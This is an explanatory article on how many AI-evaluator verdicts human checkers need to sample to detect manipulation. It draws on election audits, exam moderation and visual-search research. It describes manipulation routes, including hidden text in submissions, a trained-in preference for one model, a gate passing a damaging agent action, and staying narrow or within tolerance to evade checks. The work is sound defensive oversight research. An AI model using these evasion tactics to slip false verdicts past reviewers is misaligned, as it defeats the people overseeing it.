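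A ballot-polling audit works like an opinion poll. Suppose the announced winner has 60% of the vote. In Lindeman and Stark's version, with a risk limit of 10%, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot that supports the winner and by 0.82 for each valid ballot that doesn't. The score compares how well the ballots so far fit a 59% share for the winner (the announced 60% minus a one-point cushion) with how well they fit a tie. The audit ends when the score passes 9.9, which takes 14 ballots if all of them are for the winner. If the score drops below 0.011, the auditors count all the ballots.

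In a comparison audit, people first confirm that the voting machine's records of individual ballots add up to the announced totals. They then compare a sample of ballots with the machine's records of those ballots to look for errors. Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) likens this to checking an expense report.

The comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, and its advantage grows as the race gets closer. The figures below use Lindeman and Stark's rules with a 10% risk limit. They assume a race with two candidates, no spoiled ballots and an accurate announced result.

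| Winner's share | Lead | Ballots in a polling audit (average) | Ballots in a comparison audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

A polling audit estimates the winner's share of the vote from a sample of ballots. Telling 51% from 50% requires twice the precision of telling 52% from 50%, and therefore four times the sample. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the approximate sample size as 2 ln(1/risk limit) divided by the square of the lead. Simulations in *ALPHA* show the same growth for BRAVO, the most widely tried polling method. With a risk limit of 5%, BRAVO examines an average of 149 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote, 14,930 at 51%, and 58,266 at 50.5%.

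A comparison audit looks for errors, so halving the lead only doubles the sample. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit is to divide 4.8 by the diluted margin, which is the lead as a share of all ballots cast. The 4.8 follows from the detection formula. Switching one ballot from the loser to the winner changes the lead by two votes, so a false lead of 2% requires switching at least 1% of the ballots. A 90% chance of finding at least one switched ballot requires about 230 checks. The rule gives 240, which includes a small allowance for errors.

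Merced County in California used this method after its election in November 2011. The official count gave the new mayor 2,231 votes and the runner-up 2,037. The county's voting system couldn't export its reading of each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots, and Kai Wang, a doctoral student, wrote software to read the images. His count gave the same winner a lead of 192 votes, a diluted margin of 2.70%. If the sample contained no errors, 178 ballots would have been enough, but the auditors drew 198 to allow for one small error in each direction. Wang's software had read all 198 correctly, so the audit confirmed both the mayor's election and a council race on the same ballots at a 10% risk limit.

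Other places now use risk-limiting audits routinely. Every Colorado county that conducts post-election audits compares individual ballots, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*. In 2026, officials in all 159 Georgia counties hand-counted randomly selected ballots and confirmed the outcomes of two primary races at a 5% risk limit (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026).

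The number of checks needed depends heavily on whether people check single items or whole batches. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that an audit comparing whole batches should have needed about 103,000, while a card-by-card method of his would have needed about 1,300. Lindeman and Stark explain that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts, because ballots from the same precinct tend to share the same problems. For the same reason, people checking an AI evaluator learn more from single verdicts spread across the whole evaluation than from the same number of verdicts in a few complete batches.

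### The smallest manipulation that changes the decision

An operator can use the method of a comparison audit to decide how many AI verdicts to check. The operator works out the smallest number of manipulated verdicts that would change the decision, then checks enough verdicts to find at least one of them.

Suppose an AI evaluator compares two models, A and B, on 10,000 items and prefers A on 5,100 and B on 4,900. Each flipped verdict changes the lead by two, so if 100 of A's wins are false, the true result is a tie. By the hypergeometric formula, 294 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If A leads by 20, ten false wins are enough to hide a tie, and the same 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 2,590 checks.

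People can save about half of this work by skipping the items that B won, since only false wins for A could have put A ahead.

| Result (A to B) | Flips that produce a tie | Random checks among all 10,000 verdicts | Random checks among A's wins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 to 4,900 | 100 | 294 | 150 |
| 5,050 to 4,950 | 50 | 581 | 293 |
| 5,010 to 4,990 | 10 | 2,588 | 1,296 |
| 5,001 to 4,999 | 1 | 9,500 | 4,751 |

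A plan based on the reported lead works even though the manipulator can influence that lead. If a system reported to be 200 verdicts ahead is not really ahead, at least 100 verdicts must be false. Flipping more verdicts widens the lead and so reduces the number of checks the operator makes, but it also leaves more false verdicts to find. The manipulator's best strategy for avoiding detection is to win narrowly, which is when the plan calls for the most checks.

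All of this works only if the operator kept the evaluator's verdict on every item. Without those records, people would have to judge a random sample themselves to see which model they preferred, as in a polling audit. With A at 51%, BRAVO would need 14,930 judgements on average, which is more than the number of items in the evaluation.

When the lead is very narrow, it often makes sense not to check any items. If A and B were equally good and each item were a coin toss, A's lead over 10,000 items would have a standard deviation of 100. A lead of 20 is therefore weak evidence that A is better, even if the evaluator has not been compromised. A developer can simply report that the two models performed equally well. Election officials and exam boards can't do this, because officials must name a winner whatever the margin and a board must pass or fail every candidate, however close to the pass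 mark.

Defining the decision narrowly also reduces the number of checks needed. In the earlier benchmark of 100 models with 100 tasks each, suppose the top model passes 78 tasks and the second passes 75. Each model has its own score, so one flipped verdict changes the gap by one, and three flips would produce a tie. Finding at least one of three manipulated verdicts anywhere in the benchmark, with 95% probability, takes about 6,300 random checks. But the only verdicts that could have wrongly put the first model ahead of the second are the first model's 78 passes and the second model's 25 fails. If the three manipulated verdicts are among those 103, 65 random checks are enough to find one with the same probability. These checks test only the order of those two models. An operator who also wants to know whether the third model deserved to win has to check that model's fails as well.

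When AI verdicts serve as rewards in training, each one changes the model slightly, and there is no tally or margin from which to calculate how many false rewards would teach it a bad habit. The operator has to choose a tolerable number by judgement, as an auditor does when setting tolerable misstatement.

### When one wrong pass is enough

For some decisions, a single manipulated verdict can do serious harm. Suppose an AI evaluator acts as a safety gate, reviewing an AI agent's proposed actions and blocking dangerous ones. It passes 2,000 actions, one of which is seriously damaging and passed only because the verdict was manipulated. To have a 95% chance of finding that verdict, people would have to check 1,900 of the 2,000 passes, so sampling would save little work compared with checking them all.

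Auditors don't rely on sampling for items where any sampling risk is unacceptable. The PCAOB tells them to examine each of these items individually, for example one that could by itself contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement.

Checking every action the gate passes can still be practical, because a wrongful block only causes delay and people can skip the 8,000 blocked actions. The workload depends on how many actions pass. If the operator makes the evaluator strict enough to pass only 50, one person can review them all in a day at ten minutes each, but the agent can do less. The review must also happen before the action, whereas an election audit can still correct the result days after the vote.

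GAO describes a compromise for accounts that contain a few very large items. The auditor checks, for instance, every inventory item worth more than $10 million and samples the rest. An operator could similarly have people check every pass that gives an agent access to money or to critical systems, and sample the routine ones. The operator should use fixed rules to decide which actions are routine, because if the evaluator decides, someone who can manipulate its verdicts could get a dangerous action into the group that people rarely check.

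### What a checker can compare a verdict with

An auditor who doubts an invoice can look for the delivery note or ask the supplier, and an election official can look at the ballot. Lindeman and Stark's method assumes that each ballot has a correct interpretation, and they say that officials must set the rules for interpreting ballots before the audit starts. Even then, a machine sometimes reads a faint mark as no vote, but one that works properly should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

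If an AI evaluator reports that a program passed its tests, a person can run the tests again. But if it prefers one essay or one chatbot's advice to another, there may be no fact that settles which is better, and two careful people can disagree.

Honest disagreement causes trouble for election methods. Suppose A again leads by 200, a diluted margin of 2%, and people disagree with an honest evaluator on 10% of items, half in each direction. Suppose also that every disagreement is mild, meaning that the person calls the item a tie where the evaluator named a winner. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, a disagreement that reduces A's lead adds 70 to the required sample, and one that increases it subtracts 42. On average, every 20 checks produce one of each, which adds 28 to the required sample. Because the required sample grows faster than the number of checks, the audit ends in a full recount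 even though nobody has tampered with anything.

The operator can avoid this by counting only the verdicts that look manipulated, not ordinary disagreements. That brings the number of checks back to 294, or 150 among A's wins. But in an election audit nobody has to work out why a record is wrong, and this approach gives up that advantage, which is one of the best features of such an audit. Checkers now have to tell manipulation from a difference of opinion, and the calculation assumes they always can.

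Both kinds of audit also rely on records that nobody has altered. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". In Merced, officials posted Wang's reading of every ballot online before drawing the sample, so anyone could check that it didn't change later. To find sales missing from a company's books, GAO has auditors start from a separate source, such as the shipping log, and trace each shipment to the accounts. An operator of an AI evaluator can guard against both altered and missing records by saving each submission and verdict as it arrives, somewhere that neither the evaluator nor anyone it judges can change, and drawing the sample from that copy.

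## How do human error and honest disagreement change the number?

Checking 299 random verdicts gives a 95% chance of finding a manipulation that affects 1% of them, but only if the checker recognises every manipulated verdict on sight. Real checkers miss some. The chance that a checker recognises a manipulated verdict when looking at one is the checker sensitivity, *s*. A random check then reveals the manipulation only if it lands on a manipulated verdict (probability *p*) and the checker also recognises it (probability *s*). The chance of both is *ps*, which replaces *p* in the formula:

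detection probability = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

When *ps* is small, 95% detection takes about 3/(*ps*) checks, so halving *s* doubles the number, just as halving the prevalence does.

| Checker sensitivity | Checks for 95% detection at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 70% | 427 | 4,279 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 25% | 1,197 | 11,982 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

In a small batch, more checks can't always make up for a weak checker. If four of 10,000 verdicts are manipulated, a perfect checker needs about 5,270 checks for 95% detection. A checker with a 50% chance of recognising each manipulated verdict would miss all four 6% of the time even after checking all 10,000, so no sample is large enough for 95% detection.

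The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. That holds if a checker with 50% sensitivity has an even chance of catching each manipulated verdict. But 50% could also be an average over two methods of manipulation, one that checkers always notice and one they never notice. If the manipulator uses the second, checkers will find nothing however many verdicts they examine. An operator should therefore estimate sensitivity separately for each method of manipulation it worries about, and plan for the lowest figure.

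### Why people miss rare things

Most of the evidence on how well people find rare faults comes from visual search, in which someone looks for a target among similar objects. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

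Testing checkers on a set with many manipulated verdicts can lead an operator to plan too few checks for real use, where manipulation is rarer. Suppose half of the verdicts in the test are manipulated and the checkers catch 93% of them. An operator who expects 1% of verdicts to be manipulated in real use would then plan 321 checks. If the checkers caught only 70% of manipulated verdicts in real use, as in Wolfe's experiment, the operator would need 427.

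Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They measured separately how well people tell targets from other objects and how much evidence people want before reporting a target. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them apart did not reliably change, but the amount of evidence they wanted rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because their data were incomplete.

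Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

The effect may be much stronger at the prevalences that matter here. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis by Mitroff and Biggs of about 200 million trials from a phone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were playing for fun, and the rare items may also have been harder to see. If checkers of AI verdicts did as badly at a prevalence of 0.1%, they would need about 11,100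 checks instead of 2,995.

Checking an essay mark, though, is closer to classification than to looking for a gun in a suitcase, and in classification the effect of rarity can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include doubtful cases in it. With feedback after each answer, they became too reluctant to use the category, as in visual search. People who check AI verdicts seldom find out whether they were right, so as manipulation becomes rarer, they might raise more false alarms rather than miss more of it.

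Inattention can also cause reviewers to miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. That seems a real danger for someone who is on the two-hundredth essay of the week and has yet to find anything wrong.

### Planting faults for checkers to find

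Airports deal with the problem by projecting stored images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. The software notifies screeners afterwards that the threat was not real. Exam boards similarly insert already-marked answers into an examiner's work.

One use of planted faults is to measure sensitivity, the share of faults that checkers find. CASRA (2024), a Swiss research centre, studied this share for screeners at a European airport, using two years of records that covered 669,168 decisions by 1,706 people. An operator of an AI evaluator would have far fewer decisions to study. If checkers found 70 of 100 planted manipulations, their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. At 60%, it takes 498 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one manipulation when 1% of items are manipulated.

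The other use is to keep checkers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. This worked whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered among the rest, and false alarms stayed rare. An earlier series of experiments by Wolfe's group was less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies tested, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

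Planting 50 extra items for every 250 adds 20% to the checkers' work. A bigger limitation is that planted items have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the extra displays helped with each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in them. Checkers who practise on essays with hidden text will probably get better at noticing hidden text, but may get no better at noticing a verdict changed in some other way.

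The realism of planted images matters less than one might expect. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, screeners rated a sample of planted airport images and found visible flaws or implausible scenes in 34% of them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found flaws in about one image in six, but these had only a small effect on detection.

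### When the only clue is a different mark

We have assumed so far that the checker can recognize a manipulated verdict at least some of the time. Often, though, the checker can see only that the evaluator's mark differs from the one a person would have given, which also happens with honest evaluators.

Suppose people disagree with an uncompromised evaluator on 10% of items. If someone manipulates 1% of the verdicts, the disagreement rate can rise to 11% at most. An operator who only counts disagreements needs a cut-off between the two rates. The sample must be large enough that an uncompromised evaluator exceeds the cut-off only 5% of the time and a compromised one exceeds it 95% of the time.

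In a sample of *n* checks, an honest evaluator's disagreement rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/*n*), or 0.300/√*n*. The compromised evaluator's rate varies around 11% with a standard deviation of √(0.11 × 0.89/*n*), or 0.313/√*n*. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average and another 5% lie that far below it. The cut-off must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above 10% and 1.645 below 11%, and both distances have to fit into a gap of one percentage point:

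1.645 × (0.300 + 0.313)/√*n* = 0.01

This gives √*n* ≈ 101 and *n* ≈ 10,200. If a checker can recognise a manipulated verdict on sight, the operator needs to find only one, which takes 299 checks.

| Prevalence | Checks if manipulation is recognisable on sight | Checks if people only count disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 470 |
| 1% | 299 | about 10,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 980,000 |

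Making manipulation ten times rarer multiplies the first number by about ten and the second by about a hundred, once manipulation is rare.

The 10,200 checks are enough only if the operator knows that the honest disagreement rate is exactly 10%. If the operator has to estimate that rate from an earlier, clean period, that period and the current one each need about 20,300 checks. The honest rate can also change. A harder essay question, for example, could easily raise it by a percentage point, and the operator would wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the evaluator.

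What checkers look for can therefore matter more than how many verdicts they see. If 1% of verdicts are manipulated, a checker who recognises only one manipulated verdict in ten, but never flags an honest one, needs 2,995 checks. Counting disagreements requires more than three times as many.

### How often do trained examiners disagree?

The 10% is only an example. English school exams give a better idea of how far careful people differ, because exam boards routinely compare examiners' marks with those of senior examiners. The senior examiners' marks are called "definitive", and the grade they produce is the definitive grade. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) analysed 16.4 million marking events for Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England. A candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification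 to 52% in one English language and literature qualification. The chance of receiving a grade no more than one away from the definitive grade was above 95% in every qualification.

If people disagreed with an honest AI evaluator's grades that often, detecting a one-point rise in disagreement would take about 4,600 checks in the mathematics qualification and about 27,000 in the English one.

Grades on single exam papers are less reliable than grades for whole qualifications, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. In 2016 figures, the average chance that a single paper received the definitive grade was about 95% in French, 85% in physics and just over 50% in English literature, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* puts history at just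 over 62%.

Newer figures are scarce. Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published the grade reliability of whole qualifications by subject only once, in November 2018. When a member of Parliament asked about exam marking, Ofqual (2025) pointed to its published research and gave no new numbers. Tes (2025) reports that the share of grades challenged fell from 5.1% to 4.6% that year, but that share doesn't measure how often examiners disagree.

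In a more direct test, *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers. The standard deviation of the differences from the principal examiner's marks was below 2% of the available marks in GCSE mathematics, an exam taken at about age 16. It was almost 16% in one AS-level English literature paper, usually taken a year later. On a 50-mark paper, that is less than one mark in mathematics and about eight in literature. If a manipulator added five marks to a literature script, the change would be well within the normal range.

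On average, the spreads were about a third wider than in the exam boards' own data for the same papers. Holmes and colleagues suggest that this is because their examiners had less at stake and because the boards tend to choose clear-cut answers when they monitor examiners. An operator who estimates honest disagreement from easy items will likewise set the expected rate too low, and will then mistake ordinary disagreement for tampering.

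### Judging without seeing the verdict

A checker who can see the evaluator's verdict may drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a checker who might have given an essay 11 out of 20 on their own may give it 14 after seeing that the AI did. If half of the checkers who would have noticed a false mark accept it instead, sensitivity halves and the required number of checks doubles.

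To measure how consistent marking is, exam boards have two examiners mark a sample of long answers without seeing each other's marks. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes this method and warns that marks which are not independent would probably make marking look more consistent than it is. The same would apply to an AI evaluator if its checkers had seen its verdicts.

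How much an AI verdict sways human checkers probably depends on the task and on how much they trust the system. An operator can measure the effect by hiding the verdict in a random half of the checks. If checkers disagree with the evaluator on 10% of items when the verdict is hidden and 5% when they can see it, about 600 checks in each half are enough to detect the difference, with the same error rates as before.

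Blind judging also takes longer, because the checker has to mark the work from scratch. If it doubles both the time per check and the sensitivity, the operator needs half as many checks but the same number of hours. So blind judging saves time only if it raises sensitivity by a larger factor than it raises the time per check. It also hides the evaluator's explanation, which may contain a clue. Checkers can solve this by recording their own mark before opening the evaluator's verdict and reasons.

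### Ignoring small differences

Exam boards let an examiner differ from the definitive mark by a set number of marks, called the tolerance, without consequences. An operator can set a tolerance for an AI evaluator and count only the differences that exceed it. Most honest disagreements are small, so this leaves many of them out of the count.

Rhead and colleagues' 2016 report gives the size of the difference for about 2.2 million physics answers marked in 2015. The table shows what would happen if people and an honest AI evaluator differed in the same way and someone manipulated 1% of the verdicts, making each at least two marks too generous.

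| Differences counted | Share of honest verdicts | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 5.3% | about 5,900 |
| Two marks or more | 0.62% | about 1,100 |
| Two marks or more, too generous only | 0.29% | about 750 |

The tolerance requires no extra checks, but it hides small manipulations, and one extra mark can lift a borderline candidate to the next grade. Counting only generous verdicts also misses a manipulator who lowers a rival's mark.

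The tolerance has to be much wider in essay subjects. For the literature paper with the largest spread, a band of two standard deviations either side would cover differences of up to 32% of the available marks. A consistent lean in one direction doesn't prove tampering. In Holmes and colleagues' study, the examiners for one AS history paper were more generous than the principal examiner by an average of 11% of the available marks.

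### A second opinion

Another remedy is to have two people check each verdict. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) found that double marking helped a great deal in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s. In one, four teachers marked the essay answers in 290 biology scripts. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged the marks in pairs. Later research found small gains. One study of 512,224 marks from live exams found that double marking would barely improve a candidate's chance of getting the right grade. It would also need twice as many examiners, whose pay is one of an exam board's largest costs.

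Those studies examined whether two people give a fairer mark than one. For finding manipulation, having a second person check the same verdicts is usually a poor use of time. Suppose each checker recognises half of the manipulated verdicts, independently of the other. Together they recognise 75%, so at a prevalence of 1% they need to examine 398 verdicts. That takes 796 checks, while one checker alone needs 598, so it is better to give the second person different verdicts. The exception is a small batch in which one person has already checked most of the verdicts. In the batch with four manipulated verdicts, two such checkers who each examined everything would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one.

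The evidence from visual search is also mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

A second person is more useful as an adjudicator who examines only the verdicts that the first checker disputes. With 10% honest disagreement and a prevalence of 1%, 299 checks produce about 33 disputes, three of them over manipulated verdicts, so adjudication adds only about 11% to the number of checks. However, adjudicators can be wrong too. If the first checker notices 80% of manipulated verdicts and the adjudicator confirms 80% of those, together they catch 64%, and the operator needs 467 checks instead of 373.

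Choosing a more senior adjudicator may not help much. In Holmes and colleagues' study, team leaders differed from the principal examiner by an average of 6.6% of the available marks, and ordinary examiners by 7.4%. An adjudicator who only gives a third mark adds another opinion, but evidence about where the verdict came from settles most disputes.

### Looking for signs of tampering

An adjudicator or a first checker can look for that evidence by comparing the submission with the copy saved on arrival, looking for text that a normal reader wouldn't see, and checking whether the evaluator's reasons fit the work. They can also run the evaluator again on a copy without the hidden text. If the mark falls sharply, the hidden text had probably raised it.

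Looking for traces of manipulation makes each check longer, but takes far less time overall than counting disagreements. If each check took 20 minutes instead of ten, 299 checks would take about 100 hours. The 10,200 checks needed to notice a one-point rise in disagreement would take 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The saving depends on the manipulation leaving a trace that checkers know how to find. There are no good figures for how often they would find one, so an operator should test its checkers on planted examples before assuming a high sensitivity.

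Some manipulation leaves no trace in any single item. If training has given an evaluator a hidden preference for one model, the submission is clean, the records are intact and the explanation may be plausible. The only clue is that too many of the errors favour that model. In the earlier benchmark of 100 models, the 20 false passes hardly change the overall disagreement rate, but they can raise the rate on the favoured model's verdicts from 10% to 30%, and about 40 checks of those verdicts are enough to detect the increase. But the operator has to know which model to check. Checking 40 verdicts for every model takes 4,000 checks, and a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about five models that the evaluator doesn't favour.

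## What do exam moderation records show about small samples?

English exam boards spot-check teachers' marks on a large scale. Teachers mark the coursework for many GCSEs and for many A levels, which pupils usually take at about 18, and an exam board then rechecks a sample from each school, a process called moderation. Teachers have a motive to be generous, and the board never sees most of the work. An operator who spot-checks an AI evaluator is in a similar position to the board. The teachers' marks are still human judgements. The boards' shared rules, JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026), forbid teachers to use AI as the sole or main marker.

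### From the teacher's mark to the final mark

A school marks every candidate's work and sends all the marks to the board, which then chooses the work it wants to see. Moderation can't begin until every mark has arrived, according to Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026). The order matters for the same reason as in an election audit. A school that knew the sample in advance could take more care over those marks. Pearson, another board, changed its procedure in 2026 so that A level History teachers must submit their marks before they see the list of sampled students (Pearson's *Important changes to mark and sample submission for A level History NEA* (2026)). The change does not cover practical performances or subjects where a moderator visits the school, according to Pearson's *General Qualifications Bulletin UK Issue 77*.

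A trained moderator then marks the sampled work against the same criteria the teacher used. The moderator starts with a few pieces and compares their own mark for each with the teacher's. If all the differences are within the tolerance for that component, the board accepts the school's marks for every candidate. Otherwise, the moderator reads more of the sample.

The boards recently increased the number of pieces they collect. Pearson's *Coursework Moderation of Internal Components and Mark Adjustments* (2022) gives the older sample sizes, and Cambridge OCR gives the current ones.

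| Candidates at the school | Sample in 2022 (Pearson) | Read first in 2022 (Pearson) | Sample now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 150 | 15 | 6 | 20 |
| 250 | 20 | 6 | 25 |

The larger sizes now apply at both boards. Pearson adopted them in January 2026 for Project qualifications and in June 2026 for GCSEs and A levels, according to its *General Qualifications Bulletin UK Issue 73* (2025). Eduqas, part of the Welsh board WJEC, announced the same sizes in a newsletter (2026) and said they match those of other boards.

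Pearson increased the sample size mainly to avoid asking schools for extra work late in the season, rather than to catch more errors. It says moderators will review the sample as before. A school with 200 candidates now sends 20 pieces, but the moderator may still read only about six if those six raise no concern.

### How the board adjusts marks

When the differences are too large, the board usually adjusts the marks by linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts the moderator's marks from the school's. Gill (2015), in *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment*, works through an example from OCR, as Cambridge OCR was then called. The work is out of 40, the tolerance is two marks, and the moderator has read 15 pieces. The line is:

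moderator's mark = 0.84 × school's mark + 3.62

A school mark of 36 becomes 34, a 16 becomes 17 and a 6 becomes 9. Because some changes exceed two marks, the board applies the line to every candidate at the school, including those whose work the moderator has not read. If no change had exceeded two marks, the school's marks would have stood, even though the moderator disagreed by more than two marks on three of the 15 pieces.

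The line corrects for the school's overall marking standard, not for errors in individual candidates' marks. In Gill's example, the teacher gave two candidates 36 each and the moderator gave them 34 and 32, but both end up with 34. Another candidate, with 27 from the teacher and 28 from the moderator, ends up with 26, which is lower than either mark. AQA's *Moderation of Centre Assessed Work* defends this on the grounds that it would be unfair to treat sampled candidates differently from the rest.

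Some patterns of marks don't fit a line. If the moderator and the school rank the candidates very differently, the board may have all the work marked again. If one candidate's mark is far out of line with the others, Cambridge OCR gives that candidate the moderator's mark and leaves them out of the calculation for everyone else. In exceptional cases it does this for two candidates.

This method works badly against rare manipulation. Suppose one of 20 sampled candidates received ten marks too many and the other 19 were marked correctly. The average difference is half a mark, usually too little to move the line beyond a tolerance of two, so the board accepts the school's other marks. The board corrects the false mark, but Cambridge OCR's procedure does not require it to look for similar marks outside the sample. An operator who used this procedure to check an AI evaluator would treat the best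 evidence of tampering as statistical noise.

### What six or 20 pieces can find

Suppose a school has 200 candidates and someone has inflated ten of their marks by more than the tolerance. By the hypergeometric formula, a random sample of 20 pieces of work has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. With six pieces, the chance is only 27%, which is more realistic because the moderator reads the rest only if something in the first few looks wrong. A 95% chance would take 51 pieces.

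The boards want work from across the range of marks, so real samples are not purely random. Pearson always includes the highest-marked and lowest-marked candidates. This guarantees that a false mark will be checked if it puts someone at the top of the school, but it leaves fewer places for everyone else. If the ten inflated marks are all in the middle of the range, where a small change can move a candidate over a grade boundary, the chance that the first six pieces include one falls to 19%.

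Some boards' rules reduced the chance much further. Cuff (2017), in *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements*, reports that these boards let a moderator set aside one piece per sample as an outlier, so only a second large difference triggers more reading. Six random pieces have a 3% chance of including two or more of the ten inflated marks.

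Cuff also interviewed ten moderators. One board let its moderators choose some of the pieces to check, but one moderator said the board advised against choosing any with a mark below 20, so those pieces had little or no chance of being checked. Moderators could also see the teacher's marks and comments, which Cuff warns may make them more likely to agree with the teacher, as with the anchoring described earlier.

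Small samples are much better at finding a fault that affects all of a school's marking. If a school is so generous that half of its marks exceed the tolerance, a random sample of six pieces has a 98% chance of including at least one of those marks. More pieces add little to an estimate of how generous a marker is on average. Going from six pieces to 24 only halves the uncertainty in that average, and halving it again takes 96. Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *NAA enhancing the quality of marking project*, had 98 exam scripts marked again to test the effect of sample size and found little benefit beyond a certain size.

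A first sample with every mark within tolerance, however, rules out very little. Even if 77 of the 200 marks were outside the tolerance, a random sample of six would include none of them about 5% of the time. Six clean checks of an AI evaluator would be equally weak evidence.

### A manipulation inside the tolerance

Unexpected GCSE English results in 2012 led to an Ofqual inquiry. Teachers had marked 60% of the assessment themselves. Many pupils already had a grade for their written exam, and exam boards had published the grade boundaries from January, so teachers could work out how many coursework marks each pupil seemed to need for a particular grade.

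Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012) found that marks clustered around the assumed grade boundaries to an unprecedented degree. The usual moderation tolerance was 6% of the marks. On a component worth 60% of the qualification, that allows up to 3.6 extra points out of 100, which Ofqual concluded was enough to take a large proportion of students over a boundary. Moderators left most schools' marks unchanged. Ofqual wrote that moderation was not strong enough to find and counter the problem and "was not designed to do so".

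Ofqual did not conclude that all these teachers had cheated. Knowing the target could also have affected how they taught or ran the assessments. But the case still shows why a larger sample would not catch this kind of manipulation, because checkers who accept every difference within the tolerance will never flag a false mark that stays within it.

The clustering was visible only in pupils' total marks for the whole qualification. Moderators worked on one unit at a time, before anyone could calculate those totals. The examiners who set the grade boundaries did see that teachers had been too generous and set the June boundaries higher than January's. That corrected the national results, but the higher boundaries also applied to pupils whose teachers had marked strictly.

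An operator who uses a tolerance for an AI evaluator should therefore also look at where the small differences fall. An extra mark or two given at random is harmless on average. If the extra marks go mostly to work just below the pass mark, someone may be trying to get that work to pass.

### How often moderation changes marks

Gill's records cover 35,011 sets of school marks that OCR moderated in June 2012. In 28.0% of the sets, the moderator found at least one difference larger than the tolerance. OCR adjusted 22.5% of the sets, and in the others with such a difference, the calculated changes were small enough to ignore. Adjustment rates varied greatly between components. OCR adjusted marks from none of the 191 schools in one component and from 69 of the 90 in another.

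Most adjustments corrected lenient marking. Among candidates at the adjusted schools, 83.4% lost marks and 5.8% gained marks. Marks fell by an average of 3.9, or 6.7% of the maximum. In the sampled work, the correlation between the school's marks and the moderator's was above 0.95 at almost 82% of adjusted schools. Teachers and moderators at these schools largely agreed on which work was better, but the teachers gave higher marks.

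These figures are good evidence that small samples can detect leniency across a whole school, but almost no evidence about isolated false marks. In the other 72% of cases, the moderator found no large difference and read no further, so the evidence for most schools came from about six pieces of work. As Gill notes, nobody knows what marks the unsampled candidates should have received. The 72% acceptance rate could therefore occur whether no marks were manipulated or several were manipulated at every large school.

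*A focus on teacher assessment reliability in GCSE and GCE*, a summary written when supervised coursework was new, found almost no British empirical research on the subject from the previous 20 years.

An exam board could estimate how often manipulated marks get past moderation by re-marking unsampled work from schools whose marks it had accepted. If it re-marked 300 pieces chosen at random from across the country and found no manipulated marks, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the share of such work with manipulated marks, assuming that its checkers could recognise them. An operator of an AI evaluator can do the same by sometimes checking items from batches that have already passed.

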